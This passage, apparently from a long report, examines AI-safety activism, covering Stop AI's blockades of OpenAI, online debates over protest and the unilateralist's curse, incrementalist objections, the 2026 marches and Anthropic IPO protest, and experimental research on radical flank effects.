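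OpenAI's offices were closed for the weekend. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors, and Reichstadter fastened a steel chain through the handles. Five people stayed at the entrance. OpenAI called 911. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, which relies on evidence from Kaufmyn's later trial, says officers told the group that they were on private property but could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused. Police warned them about trespassing charges, arrested three one at a time and cut the chain with bolt cutters. The three were apparently Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Derek Allen, since separate accounts mention the arrest or citation of each. As officers walked him to the van, Allen said that AI would destroy humanity within a few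 years and that anyone could do what he was doing.

### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum voted Ellen's October announcement, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, down to a score of minus 13. The most popular reply scored plus 121. In it, a user called titotal argued that Stop AI's press release would hurt the group's own cause. The release put the chance of extinction from AGI above 99%, in bold type with red highlighting, and titotal expected readers to check this figure and find that only a fringe minority agreed, even among experts who worry about AI. Ellen accepted most of the criticism. Another user, ClimateDoc, thought the problem mattered less than titotal supposed, because climate groups had also made claims that went beyond the science and had grown anyway.

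Oscar Sykes found an error in the press release's other figure, the claim that AI experts put the risk of extinction at 14% to 30%. The 14% came from a survey of AI researchers in which the average answer was 14.4% but the median was only 5%, so a minority of very worried researchers had pulled up the average. The question also covered outcomes other than extinction, such as people permanently losing control of their future, and asked about the next hundred years. Ellen acknowledged the mistake.

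The figure of 99% comes from a separate argument, which also concerns a long period. Ellen reasons that complex machines eventually fail in ways their makers didn't foresee, and that no control system can catch every failure of an AGI that keeps changing itself. If the chance of a fatal failure is the same small *p* every year, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the years pass. With a yearly risk of 1%, the cumulative risk would reach 99% after about 458 years. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the yearly risk need not stay the same, since people and automated systems find and correct errors, which is why failures at chip factories don't build up until everyone there is dead. Ellen replied that factories depend on living workers and so can't become too dangerous to them, whereas an AGI that maintained itself would not have that restraint.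 He may be right, but his argument gives no reason to expect the disaster soon.

Ellen does not expect AGI soon, and wrote in the post that AGI within a year "makes no sense". When the commenter Vasco Grilo put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years below one in a million, Ellen agreed as far as AI was concerned. He supported the blockades because he thought OpenAI was already doing harm, through job losses, deepfakes, and the use of people's writing and pictures without permission. Kaufmyn supported the same blockades but disagreed completely with Ellen about when AGI would arrive.

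A user called MaxRa thought the protest might come too soon. MaxRa argued that the public saw no immediate danger, so people might ridicule a barricade, and that the press would treat one more kindly after a concrete harm. Ellen answered with his list of existing harms but granted that no single major accident had happened yet.

Jason, a former law clerk at an appeals court, raised the most practical objection. Ellen had written that if the group won in court with a necessity defense, arguing that it had acted to prevent a greater harm, it might be free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances. Jason replied that an acquittal generally sets no binding precedent, and that prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so a higher court couldn't use the case to set one. Even a binding precedent against convicting the protesters would not necessarily stop police or OpenAI from physically removing them, and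 OpenAI could also sue them for damages. Jason stressed that he had not looked up California law.

Ellen said he had doubted the idea of a free pass himself and had not considered a lawsuit. He didn't mind police moving the protesters, which he called part of the process. Jason acknowledged that a prosecutor who loses one such case may decide not to bring the next, and that activists can reasonably aim for that, though it would be much less than a legal right to block the doors.

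### How much depends on the deadline

The admissions by AI companies are the easiest part of Stop AI's argument to defend. The companies' chief executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Altman described a worst case in which everyone dies. Stop AI weakens this evidence by also quoting his old line that AI will probably end the world but will produce great companies first, which Ellen himself calls a joke. Admitting that something could happen is also weaker than admitting that it is likely. OpenAI maintains that it is building AGI to benefit all of humanity.

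There is less support for the deadline of one to three years. Stop AI's July 2025 press release cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 50% chance that AI tries to take over within five to twenty years. That is alarming, but it is a longer timeline. Even a small chance of extinction this century would be a good reason to campaign, but it would not show that lawful campaigning is too slow.

That claim depends on the deadline, because lawful campaigning had hardly begun when Stop AI blocked the road in September 2024. PauseAI was then sixteen months old. Nobody could yet say that protests and lobbying had failed, only that they would fail if AGI was about to arrive. Stop AI's point about unequal errors is a reason to do more, and sooner, but not a reason to choose a blockade over a bigger lawful protest unless the blockade works better. It also leaves out the damage a false alarm does to a group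 that needs millions of people to believe its next warning.

The polls can also support the opposite conclusion, because if most Americans want superintelligence stopped, a lawful movement has plenty of people to recruit. Ellen doubted that respondents felt strongly, since clicking an answer takes little commitment. The 63% were also not endorsing Stop AI's proposal, which would have governments destroy every model at least as capable as GPT-4 and ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would eventually limit the computing used to train a neural network to about a ten-trillionth of what the proposal says GPT-4 needed.

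### Can a blockade slow an AI company?

Stop AI claims in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of offices and data centres. Ellen repeated the claim on the Forum, then added his own view that a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to it, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. NickLaing, who voted for the post, also doubted that a barricade would do much to stop AGI but called it "a good small step".

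The effects of the blockades support the modest version. A blocked entrance keeps people out of one building, but programmers can work from home or from another office, and the computers that train large models keep running in data centres elsewhere. If each of the three blockades in 2024 had closed an office for a full working day, OpenAI would have lost just over 1% of that office's working year. The real loss was probably far smaller. The October sit-in was due to start at noon, when most staff coming in that day had presumably arrived. In February there was almost nobody to keep out, so the chain can hardly have delayed any research.

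Repetition is supposed to make up for this, but the October plan was to continue until a court kept the blockaders in jail. Others would then have to take over, and Stop AI had few people left to do so. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported about 20 members alongside Kaufmyn on the morning she was due in court in 2026. If five people blocked the door each time, as in February, and courts detained them all, a group of that size would run out after four blockades.

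Blocking data centres would make more sense, because the training happens there. Ellen expected them to be on private land with security guards ready to act, and none of the four blockades targeted one. A long blockade by thousands of people could hurt a company, but Stop AI would first have to become a mass movement. Even then, OpenAI's competitors would carry on. The proposal would deal with this by stopping the American companies first, since they lead the race, and then helping people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully, at the risk of their lives. It doesn't explain how a handful of people in Oakland would achieve this.

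### Arrest as publicity

The February protest makes much more sense as publicity. Holding it on a Saturday suited volunteers with jobs, and there was little risk of a scuffle because no employees were trying to get past. The chain and the bullhorn gave reporters something to film. The clearest sign of what the protesters wanted is that they refused an offer to move a few feet to the sidewalk. They could have kept their signs and their audience there, and the office was closed either way, so refusing added only the arrests and the court case that followed.

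Reichstadter judges the blockades by the attention they brought. He told KQED they had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason Altman was subpoenaed to testify at the trial. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people had considered whether AI might cause extinction. Reichstadter doesn't expect to persuade everyone, and told Morgan he wanted "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back", which is close to Hallam's idea of recruiting the committed few.

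By that measure the results were modest. In June 2026 Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* described scattered media attention and a group that had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco, even as public anger over data centres and AI grew. Its example of a protest that did attract notice was Reichstadter's 2025 hunger strike, which didn't involve blocking anything. Arrest is therefore one way to win publicity and perhaps not the best, though it can also lead to a trial, which a hunger strike can't.

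The two aims also conflict in court. Defendants who plead necessity claim they had to break the law to prevent harm, which is hard to argue if they chained an office that was already shut. The more openly the activists describe their arrests as a way to raise awareness, the less the blockade looks like an emergency measure.

Since late 2025 Stop AI has also talked less about imminent death. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, told The Daily Californian that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", and Kaufmyn wants the group to talk about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons as well as extinction. This may win allies, but it weakens the appeal to emergency that Reichstadter made at the doors. It could also give the group a better justification for civil disobedience. The children in Birmingham broke the law because the people in power treated them unjustly and gave them no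 fair say, not because they claimed the world was about to end. Kaufmyn's complaint that corporations are "running the world" is similar. An argument based on that complaint would not depend on when a catastrophe might happen, but it would have to explain why Americans who can vote, lobby and protest outside OpenAI every day lack a fair say about AI.

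## How incrementalists judged the two groups

Da Rui and Fournes imagine a movement in which scientists, policy experts and activists each do a different job. Many of the scientists and policy experts did not want to take part. Incrementalists objected to Stop AI's blockades, but some also disliked PauseAI's lawful protests, and their main arguments apply whether or not protesters break the law.

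### What the inside game had to lose

Incrementalists mostly play what Transformer calls the "inside game" by taking safety jobs at AI companies, advising officials or lobbying from think tanks. By 2025 they could point to several gains. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules for AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited researchers from leading companies to test models, and other countries set up similar bodies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included transparency requirements and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Safety researchers at AI companies won a share of computing power for their work.

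Incrementalists depended on trust, because a researcher can argue effectively for more safety work only while colleagues take her seriously, and officials stop consulting an adviser who seems to belong to a fringe. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, guarded its reputation. In 2025 it hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. According to Transformer, it parted with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger.

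The gains were also fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its act. Leading the Future, a network of political campaign funds, had started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Activists took these setbacks as proof that working within the political system was failing. Many incrementalists saw them as a reason for more caution, because they thought an embarrassment could badly damage a field with powerful enemies.

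### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, set out the fullest version of the cautious view in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He was responding partly to PauseAI, whose campaign against Google DeepMind had just made national news in Britain. He had also noticed that MATS, a respected training programme for safety researchers, was starting to direct young people into organising.

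Leicht first says that few people will march because of a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so a movement has to recruit them through feelings they already have about jobs, inequality, the environment or big technology companies. It also has to use very simple claims, he says, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two early and prominent figures in AI safety, were about to publish.

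Leicht also argues that an AI movement would struggle to change its demands, even though useful safety policy changes as the technology does. People in a movement judge its leaders by whether they stick to what they asked for, and a change of course can feel like betrayal. By 2025, he argues, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 or a fixed limit on training compute would have been asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so the leaders of an AI movement couldn't show their followers that a new demand was better than the old one.

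He expects other causes to fill the gap. The movement would become an "everything bagel" of populist commitments, and politicians could please it with rules that do nothing about the most serious risks.

Leicht also thinks an organised movement would damage support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, after the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had taken up public opposition to it. He believes the opposition worked because senators thought the anger was spontaneous. If safety groups had visibly organised it, the ban's supporters could have called it astroturfing, a paid campaign made to look as if it came from ordinary people. He adds in a footnote that PauseAI did take part, and that it avoided spoiling the effect only because its contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's.

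Leicht's last worry is guilt by association. A movement, he writes, "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He argues that most people know little about AI safety, so whatever protest they see on the news will define it for them. He accepts research suggesting that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart, but doubts that it could here, because the same donors may fund both. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, also supports Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.

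He therefore advises donors and established organisations to keep their distance from movement-building. He prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Minh Nguyen shares the fear of capture, although he is a former climate activist. He moved to AI safety in 2021 and later joined the startup Hud Evals. He told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who badly misunderstand the situation. His example was data centres' water use, which safety researchers and other critics of AI often disagree about. He suggests that partners who can't agree on the facts will struggle to agree on priorities.

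Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. She called some of them "very rude and dismissive, frankly, about public involvement", though she had more sympathy for those who feared polarisation. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US gave Nguyen a more practical answer, that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solution.

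Events over the next year partly supported Leicht's view. Stop AI broadened its message, as he would have predicted, and by early 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn was telling Morgan that she wanted people from every walk of life to "stand up to these billionaires". In October 2026 a group called Irreplaceable organised a national walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the Women's March, National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and a campaign called Schools Drop ICE. Only a few work mainly on AI, and most lean left, which is the polarisation that De Simone wanted to avoid. Yet these groups had signed up to a freeze on AI, which goes further than most safety researchers do. At least on paper, the safety campaigners had won their partners' support without giving up their own demand.

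*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published by the Stanford Review, a student publication, also accused effective altruists of astroturfing, alleging a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. But the alleged network consists of political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Several of those try to influence policy from the inside, so incrementalists who had never joined a protest would have faced the same accusation.

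### Complaints about PauseAI's tone

Leicht's argument is about political strategy. Complaints on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many incrementalists talk to one another, were often about how PauseAI behaved.

When someone there asked for criticisms of the group, a user named Marcus wrote that its "juvenile stunts" made safety advocates look less serious. He said its members called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, evil. When asked for evidence, he shared a video in which protesters chanted "sucks" about OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and called Amodei and Demis Hassabis reckless. He conceded that he might have misremembered the word "evil" but thought he was "directionally correct". Another user had looked up the chants and signs at other protests and found "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" tame by comparison.

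The same user suspected that Marcus's real objection was to the pause itself. Marcus did say that he was unsure whether pausing AI was a good idea, that a meaningful pause was very unlikely, and that PauseAI's position made sense only if the chance of extinction was extremely high. With those doubts, he would probably dislike a politer PauseAI too. His complaint about tone is most relevant to people who already want a pause and are choosing how to ask for one.

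Another user tried to explain the irritation by comparing AI policy to professional football. The professionals have practised together and are scoring goals when a beginner from a casual league runs onto the pitch. He makes the team look bad, and the others have to work around his mistakes. A supporter of PauseAI replied that the professionals had no strikers, and that many of them were taking money from the other side to throw the match. The answer was "That's just completely false. Sorry I can't say more". The supporter said this secrecy was part of the problem.

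That exchange shows a weakness of working from the inside. The best work may happen in private meetings that would end if anyone described them, so outsiders have to take its successes on trust. Everyone can see what protesters do, but few can tell whether it works. Another Forum user asked PauseAI what its advocacy had achieved and at what cost, and why it was so confident in its approach if it had no figures.

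The harshest critic on the Forum accused PauseAI of a "cargo cult approach" to social movements, meaning that it copied the look of climate campaigns without what made them effective. Climate activists can point to a scientific consensus, and this critic thought protests about AI extinction were as premature as an Extinction Rebellion action would have been in the mid-nineteenth century. The critic also expected a coalition with artists, environmentalists and campaigners against biased algorithms to pursue the wrong rules. It might restrict image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or burden small independent research groups and leave the largest companies stronger. Someone replied that model registries, safety tests and the other measures incrementalists favour would achieve nothing unless crossing a red line triggered a pause.

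### The unilateralist's curse

The argument over blockading OpenAI is older than Stop AI. In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Percy, a software engineer from Portland, asked LessWrong readers to help him picket OpenAI for a week. They downvoted his post to a score of about -30.

One reader replied that a week-long picket gives people no set time to turn up, so they would come at random, find the pavement empty and leave. Another wanted a concrete policy demand first. A third made the incrementalist case, arguing that protests create two hostile sides and that if outsiders forced OpenAI's staff to be for or against AI development, they would be for it. Private persuasion seemed more promising to this reader, such as the work of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Percy then posted a more detailed plan, and a moderator took it down, explaining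 that newcomers shouldn't use the site to coordinate plans that seemed poor. The moderator sympathised with Percy's fear but warned him about the unilateralist's curse.

This is a problem for any group whose members share a goal and can each act alone. Suppose an action would do harm, and each of *n* people independently has a small chance *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance of error each, that is 64% for 20 people and 92% for 50. Even if the group as a whole judges well, whether the action happens depends on its most optimistic member.

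In another Effective Altruism Forum discussion around that time, someone asked why people worried about AI were not using civil disobedience, and a commenter applied the unilateralist's curse to a blockade of OpenAI. Most people who considered a blockade would reject it, the commenter wrote, because it might turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work, polarise the issue or make safety research look crazy. A small minority would disagree and do it anyway, and the whole field would live with the results. The commenter advised anyone tempted to consult a larger group and listen to its objections.

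The questioner asked whether this also ruled out blockading oil companies. The commenter thought that case was different because experts agree that carbon emissions are harmful, and one more bad protest changes little after so many others. An early AI protest could set the tone for later ones. The commenter also thought that a clumsy climate policy usually cuts emissions a little, while a clumsy AI policy might do nothing to prevent extinction.

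Stop AI's founding fits the pattern well, because Kirchner and Reichstadter went ahead with illegal protest after PauseAI's leaders refused it. The Forum's disapproval didn't stop the October 2024 blockade either.

The unilateralist's curse explains how a bad action can happen against most people's judgment, but those who cited it had to assume that the action was bad. The argument also works best when people judge independently, and readers of one forum who share friends, employers and a dislike of crowds may all be wrong together. Waiting for them to agree would then let the most cautious block an action, instead of leaving the decision to the most optimistic. An activist could also apply the argument to OpenAI, because if several companies can build a dangerous AI, the one most optimistic about its safety will build it first.

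### Stop AI comes to the conferences

Until 2025, most incrementalists could ignore Stop AI, because it targeted OpenAI. That February it protested at Effective Altruism Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference series. A protester called one of the speakers, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer and insulted the audience in obscene terms. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Transformer reports that in April a protester began shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers and a prominent voice for caution. Stop AI also criticised Yudkowsky on social media, though he had campaigned against the race to AGI for longer than almost anyone.

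Shah's connection to Anthropic explains why Stop AI chose him, but its choice of Bengio and Yudkowsky is harder to explain, since both had publicly warned about the danger the group exists to prevent. Emile Torres, one of Stop AI's best-known supporters, is a fierce critic of effective altruism and has called it "sort of a cult". To many people in AI safety, Stop AI must have looked as hostile to them as to the AI companies.

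A critic on the Forum cited a "stunt" at the conference as one reason to think badly of PauseAI, but Stop AI had carried out the disruption. When someone asked what stunt this was, the critic checked with a friend, apologised and corrected the mistake. The "cargo cult" critic seems to have made the same mistake. That critic attacked PauseAI for copying other movements and then argued that blockading an AI company's office would convince no passer-by, though PauseAI has never blockaded one.

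Even people in the small community that knew the two groups best confused them. This supports Leicht's doubt that the public would clearly distinguish radicals from moderates, and undermines PauseAI's hope that careful behaviour would protect it. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, journalists, including Goldman, questioned both groups, although the groups had been separate for about two years.

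### Whether staying legal earned PauseAI any credit

Critics who opposed having a popular movement at all gave PauseAI no credit for obeying the law. Leicht's essay names PauseAI and does not mention Stop AI. His argument about shifting demands and astroturfing does not depend on whether anyone is arrested, so he would see much the same problem in both groups, and a larger, better-organised PauseAI would worry him more.

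Critics of tone had more reason to distinguish the two groups. A chant that calls Hassabis reckless is milder than calling a speaker a murderer, and PauseAI's critics usually complained that the group looked silly. Critics of tone also objected to some lawful protests by people outside PauseAI. When Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, after leaving Stop AI, a commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* thought it was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest and expected it to reach only people who already agreed with Reichstadter. That was too pessimistic, since Business Insider and The Verge covered the strikes, but the commenter correctly predicted that the strike wouldn't persuade Anthropic, which never responded.

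Others accepted PauseAI as a partner. The Future of Life Institute funded it, while Stop AI had no known institutional backer, and Leicht himself noted that PauseAI was gaining support within the field. The Forum member who wrote *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* left the conference more willing to take part in such advocacy. Staying legal seems to have helped PauseAI with people already open to campaigning, but hardly at all with those who thought campaigning itself was a mistake.

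### The activists' charge against insiders

Activists attributed this disapproval to incrementalists' closeness to AI companies. Elmore told Forum readers that they had a "mutual pact" to think well of themselves for their "corrupt relationships with the industry that's most likely to get us all killed". De Simone said more gently that some people in AI safety still treat certain companies as the good guys, although all the companies are in the same race. Stop AI's heckler made the same charge more crudely.

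Some insiders agreed. A former OpenAI employee replied to Elmore that the companies had made it "cool to race forward", and that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who believe they are immune. A technical researcher was "profoundly disappointed" by how closely effective altruists in the Bay Area worked with AI companies, though the researcher still worked with them when it improved safety.

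Those replies are good evidence that the pressure exists, because both writers had felt or seen it themselves, but they don't show that incrementalists are wrong about protest. Seeking change from the inside requires people to work with the companies, so such ties would exist even if everyone's motives were pure. The truth of Leicht's points about demands and astroturfing also doesn't depend on who makes them. The charge is stronger against insiders' private assurances that good work is going on. When insiders can't describe that work, listeners have to rely on their judgment, so it matters who pays them and who their friends are.

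Gabriel Alfour, who created the main strategy of ControlAI, criticised the field for a different reason. ControlAI lobbies politicians about extinction risk without holding demonstrations. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that policy organisations worry about respectability because they assume their task is to persuade sceptics. He thinks most politicians and ordinary people have never heard about the risk. ControlAI told British politicians about it bluntly and got members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement on extinction. This suggests incrementalists overestimated the danger of speaking plainly, but it is weak evidence about protest because ControlAI delivered its message in meetings.

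### Krueger and the marches of 2026

David Krueger went much further than Alfour. He is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who studies how to make AI reliable, and he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against AI's large-scale risks. On the morning Kaufmyn was due in court in 2026, Krueger stood with Stop AI members on the steps of San Francisco's City Hall and urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately. Gazetteer SF quoted him as saying that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Stop AI's press coordinator described Evitable as loosely affiliated with the group. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, testified in Kaufmyn's case.

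Krueger's example shows that a serious researcher could publicly side with Stop AI. It is weaker evidence that incrementalists had changed their minds, because he isn't one. By August 2026, when Democracy Now! interviewed him, he had argued in USA Today that people should stop AI while they still can. He had come to share the activists' goal, which led him to support their methods.

The marches organised by Michael Trazzi, the hunger striker who had found PauseAI's protests too brief, reached more of the cautious majority. In March 2026 his Stop the AI Race march went to the companies' San Francisco offices. The speakers included Krueger, Nate Soares and Berkeley statistics professor Will Fithian. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, Krueger wrote that most of the marchers seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone, but had generally stayed away from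 earlier protests such as PauseAI's. He guessed that timing and branding made the difference. He also noticed that almost everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going.

The demand probably helped too. The marchers asked each company's chief executive to commit to stopping if the others did. An incrementalist could support that without believing one company should stop alone, and an employee who felt trapped in the race could agree with it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published that spring, argued that a broader base might be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. A few months earlier, Transformer was still asking whether AI safety should become a mass movement.

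In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at a second march on 11 July. He quoted the writer Scott Alexander, who told readers that about half the participants came from their own circles and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups", and that this was how it "basically has to work". *You should come to the AI protest* made a similar appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. It warned readers that they would meet people who cared about data centres' water use or who refused ever to use AI, and asked them to come anyway, partly to influence those people. Nguyen had cited the dispute over water as a reason to avoid such an alliance.

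Alexander's support is notable because he had agreed to help evaluate grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for AI safety work, and Leicht had urged people in that position to stay away. The marches did run some of the risks Leicht described. According to an account in *Open Thread 428* of Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, someone on one march tried to start a chant of "You will not replace us!", a slogan that white nationalists made notorious in Charlottesville in 2017. A hostile reporter could have built a story around that moment, but the other marchers shushed the person who started it.

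### Anthropic's stock market debut

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. The ban was at least the third main demand of the year's protests, after the conditional stop and the freeze. The organisers seemed able to come up with new demands, although Leicht had feared that a movement would cling to outdated ones. It was less clear whether politicians could keep track of them.

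Karthik Tadepalli was encouraged by the turnout but thought the protest was far too friendly to Anthropic. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes signs full of inside jokes and references, including one that read "What did METR see?" and another about Anthropic's earlier statement that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI. One speaker shouted "shut it down!", then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli blamed the protesters' friendship with Anthropic's staff, quoting a protester named Hu who said "we actually like these people" and called many of the staff thoughtful and careful.

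He drew on his own experience to answer the old fear of alienating sympathetic employees. In 2022 he helped organise a strike by graduate students at the University of California, most of whom liked their own supervisors. The organisers didn't soften their demands, but they explained that the dispute was with the university, and the professors he spoke to understood. The comparison is imperfect because a ban on recursive self-improvement could end some Anthropic researchers' projects, whereas a professor doesn't lose a career if students win a pay rise.

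Tadepalli also cited a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, which reported that some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its rivals carried on. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. The employees' question doesn't fit the 2023 prediction that protest would only unite AI companies' staff against their critics, though Sun's "outside activists" may not have been the protesters. Amodei's refusal is also a poor result for the strategy of changing AI companies from within.

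Few of the people who had come to accept marching were willing to block a door. By 2:30 on the day of the IPO, most of the crowd had gone home and police had handcuffed four people for blocking the lobby entrance. Pho (2026) identified one of the four as Reichstadter in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*.

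## Whether disruptive protest helps or harms a movement's moderates

Leicht would expect the arrests outside Anthropic to count against everyone who wants safer AI. Da Rui and Fournes share that fear but also think radicals can make a lawful group's demands seem moderate. Sociologists call the effect, good or bad, that a movement's extreme wing has on support for its moderate wing the radical flank effect. Most recent research on it concerns climate protest, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

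### Contrast and guilt by association

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s, after studying the American civil rights movement. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he examined donations to the seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations, such as the NAACP, when more radical ones were active, although many people had assumed that militancy provoked a white backlash. According to Social Change Lab, the radicals in his comparison included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, so a group can count as radical simply because others in its movement are milder.

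The two main ideas about how a radical flank affects moderates predict opposite results. One is contrast, in which a person who has just heard about activists chaining a company's doors may find a group that writes to legislators reasonable by comparison. The other is guilt by association, in which the same person concludes that people who campaign about AI tend to chain doors, and thinks less of the letter-writers too.

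Historical cases rarely show whether radicals helped or harmed a movement's moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that radicals sometimes adopt harsher tactics because a moderate group is already winning the public's attention. The moderates' success would then look like a result of the radicalism even though it was the cause.

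### Experiments with invented groups

To get around this problem, Simpson and his colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, poured blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group and rated that group.

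People who had read about the radicals supported the peaceful group slightly more, with an average score of 5.25 versus 5.01. The difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about the radicals would be more supportive about 54% of the time. The second experiment used climate groups and found an effect of about the same size in standard deviations. People who had read about the radicals were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its event.

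Contrast seems to explain these results. Participants who had read about radicals felt closer to the peaceful group and rated its tactics as less radical, although the group's description had not changed. In the animal rights experiment, harsh tactics reduced support for the group that used them about four times as much as they raised support for the peaceful group.

The researchers acknowledge that their design makes participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within a short time. Someone who hears about a moderate group months after a blockade may remember only that activists of that kind cause trouble. Participants also heard nothing from the movement's opponents, who have reason to treat the two groups as one.

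The experiments varied the first group's aims as well as its tactics. Some participants read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted people to stop eating animals. The extreme aim reduced support for that group even more than the extreme tactics did, but it made no clear difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment. PauseAI US hopes that its demand for a pause will make strong regulation look moderate, and this result gives some reason to doubt that. The experiments suggest that people notice a contrast in methods more than a contrast in demands. However, the experiments measured support for groups, while PauseAI US's theory is about which policies lawmakers will consider, so the theory could still be right.

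*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports less consistent results from two further experiments. In the British experiment, with 485 people, a peaceful campaign for greener university catering gained half a standard deviation of support when readers also learned about a violent group. In the American one, 455 people read about an anti-fracking movement that had split over tactics, which is closer to the history of the AI groups. The peaceful side gained too little support to rule out chance, except among people already sympathetic to the cause. Support for the violent side was about half a standard deviation lower when readers compared it with a peaceful group instead of another violent one. If that applies to AI, comparison with PauseAI may make Stop AI look worse.

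In the largest experiment, extreme tactics did not raise support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 French people, nearly three times as many as in Simpson's two experiments combined. The researchers compared a control group with people who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure.

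How moderates respond to radicals may explain some of the disagreement. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when that group distanced itself from the radicals' actions, not when it endorsed them.

Violence probably matters too. A review by Chamberlain and Madsen, discussed in Climate Matters' *Study of the month* in January 2026, found many positive flank effects but negative ones where violence was involved. In Simpson's climate experiment, the moderates gained support even though the radicals threw stones at employees' cars. But participants read a separate description of each group, whereas people who hear about a real riot may not learn who took part. Dasch and colleagues cite a study of anti-austerity protests in Barcelona, where an unexpected riot reduced support for the movement.

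### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best evidence from a real protest comes from Britain. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, the group Stop AI cites as a model, spent a week stopping traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries over it. Social Change Lab, which knew the dates beforehand, used the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again within about a fortnight. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

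The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity. The share of people who supported it rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase that Social Change Lab estimates at 1.75 million people. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Support rose by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness, a result unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.007).

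That link is better evidence than the overall rise, because the COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight and could have lifted support for every environmental group. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that would raise support for Friends of the Earth by about 0.02 points. Support actually rose by 0.06 points. Even if the whole link is causal, Just Stop Oil's extra publicity accounts for only about a third of the increase, so the figure of 1.75 million people overstates its effect.

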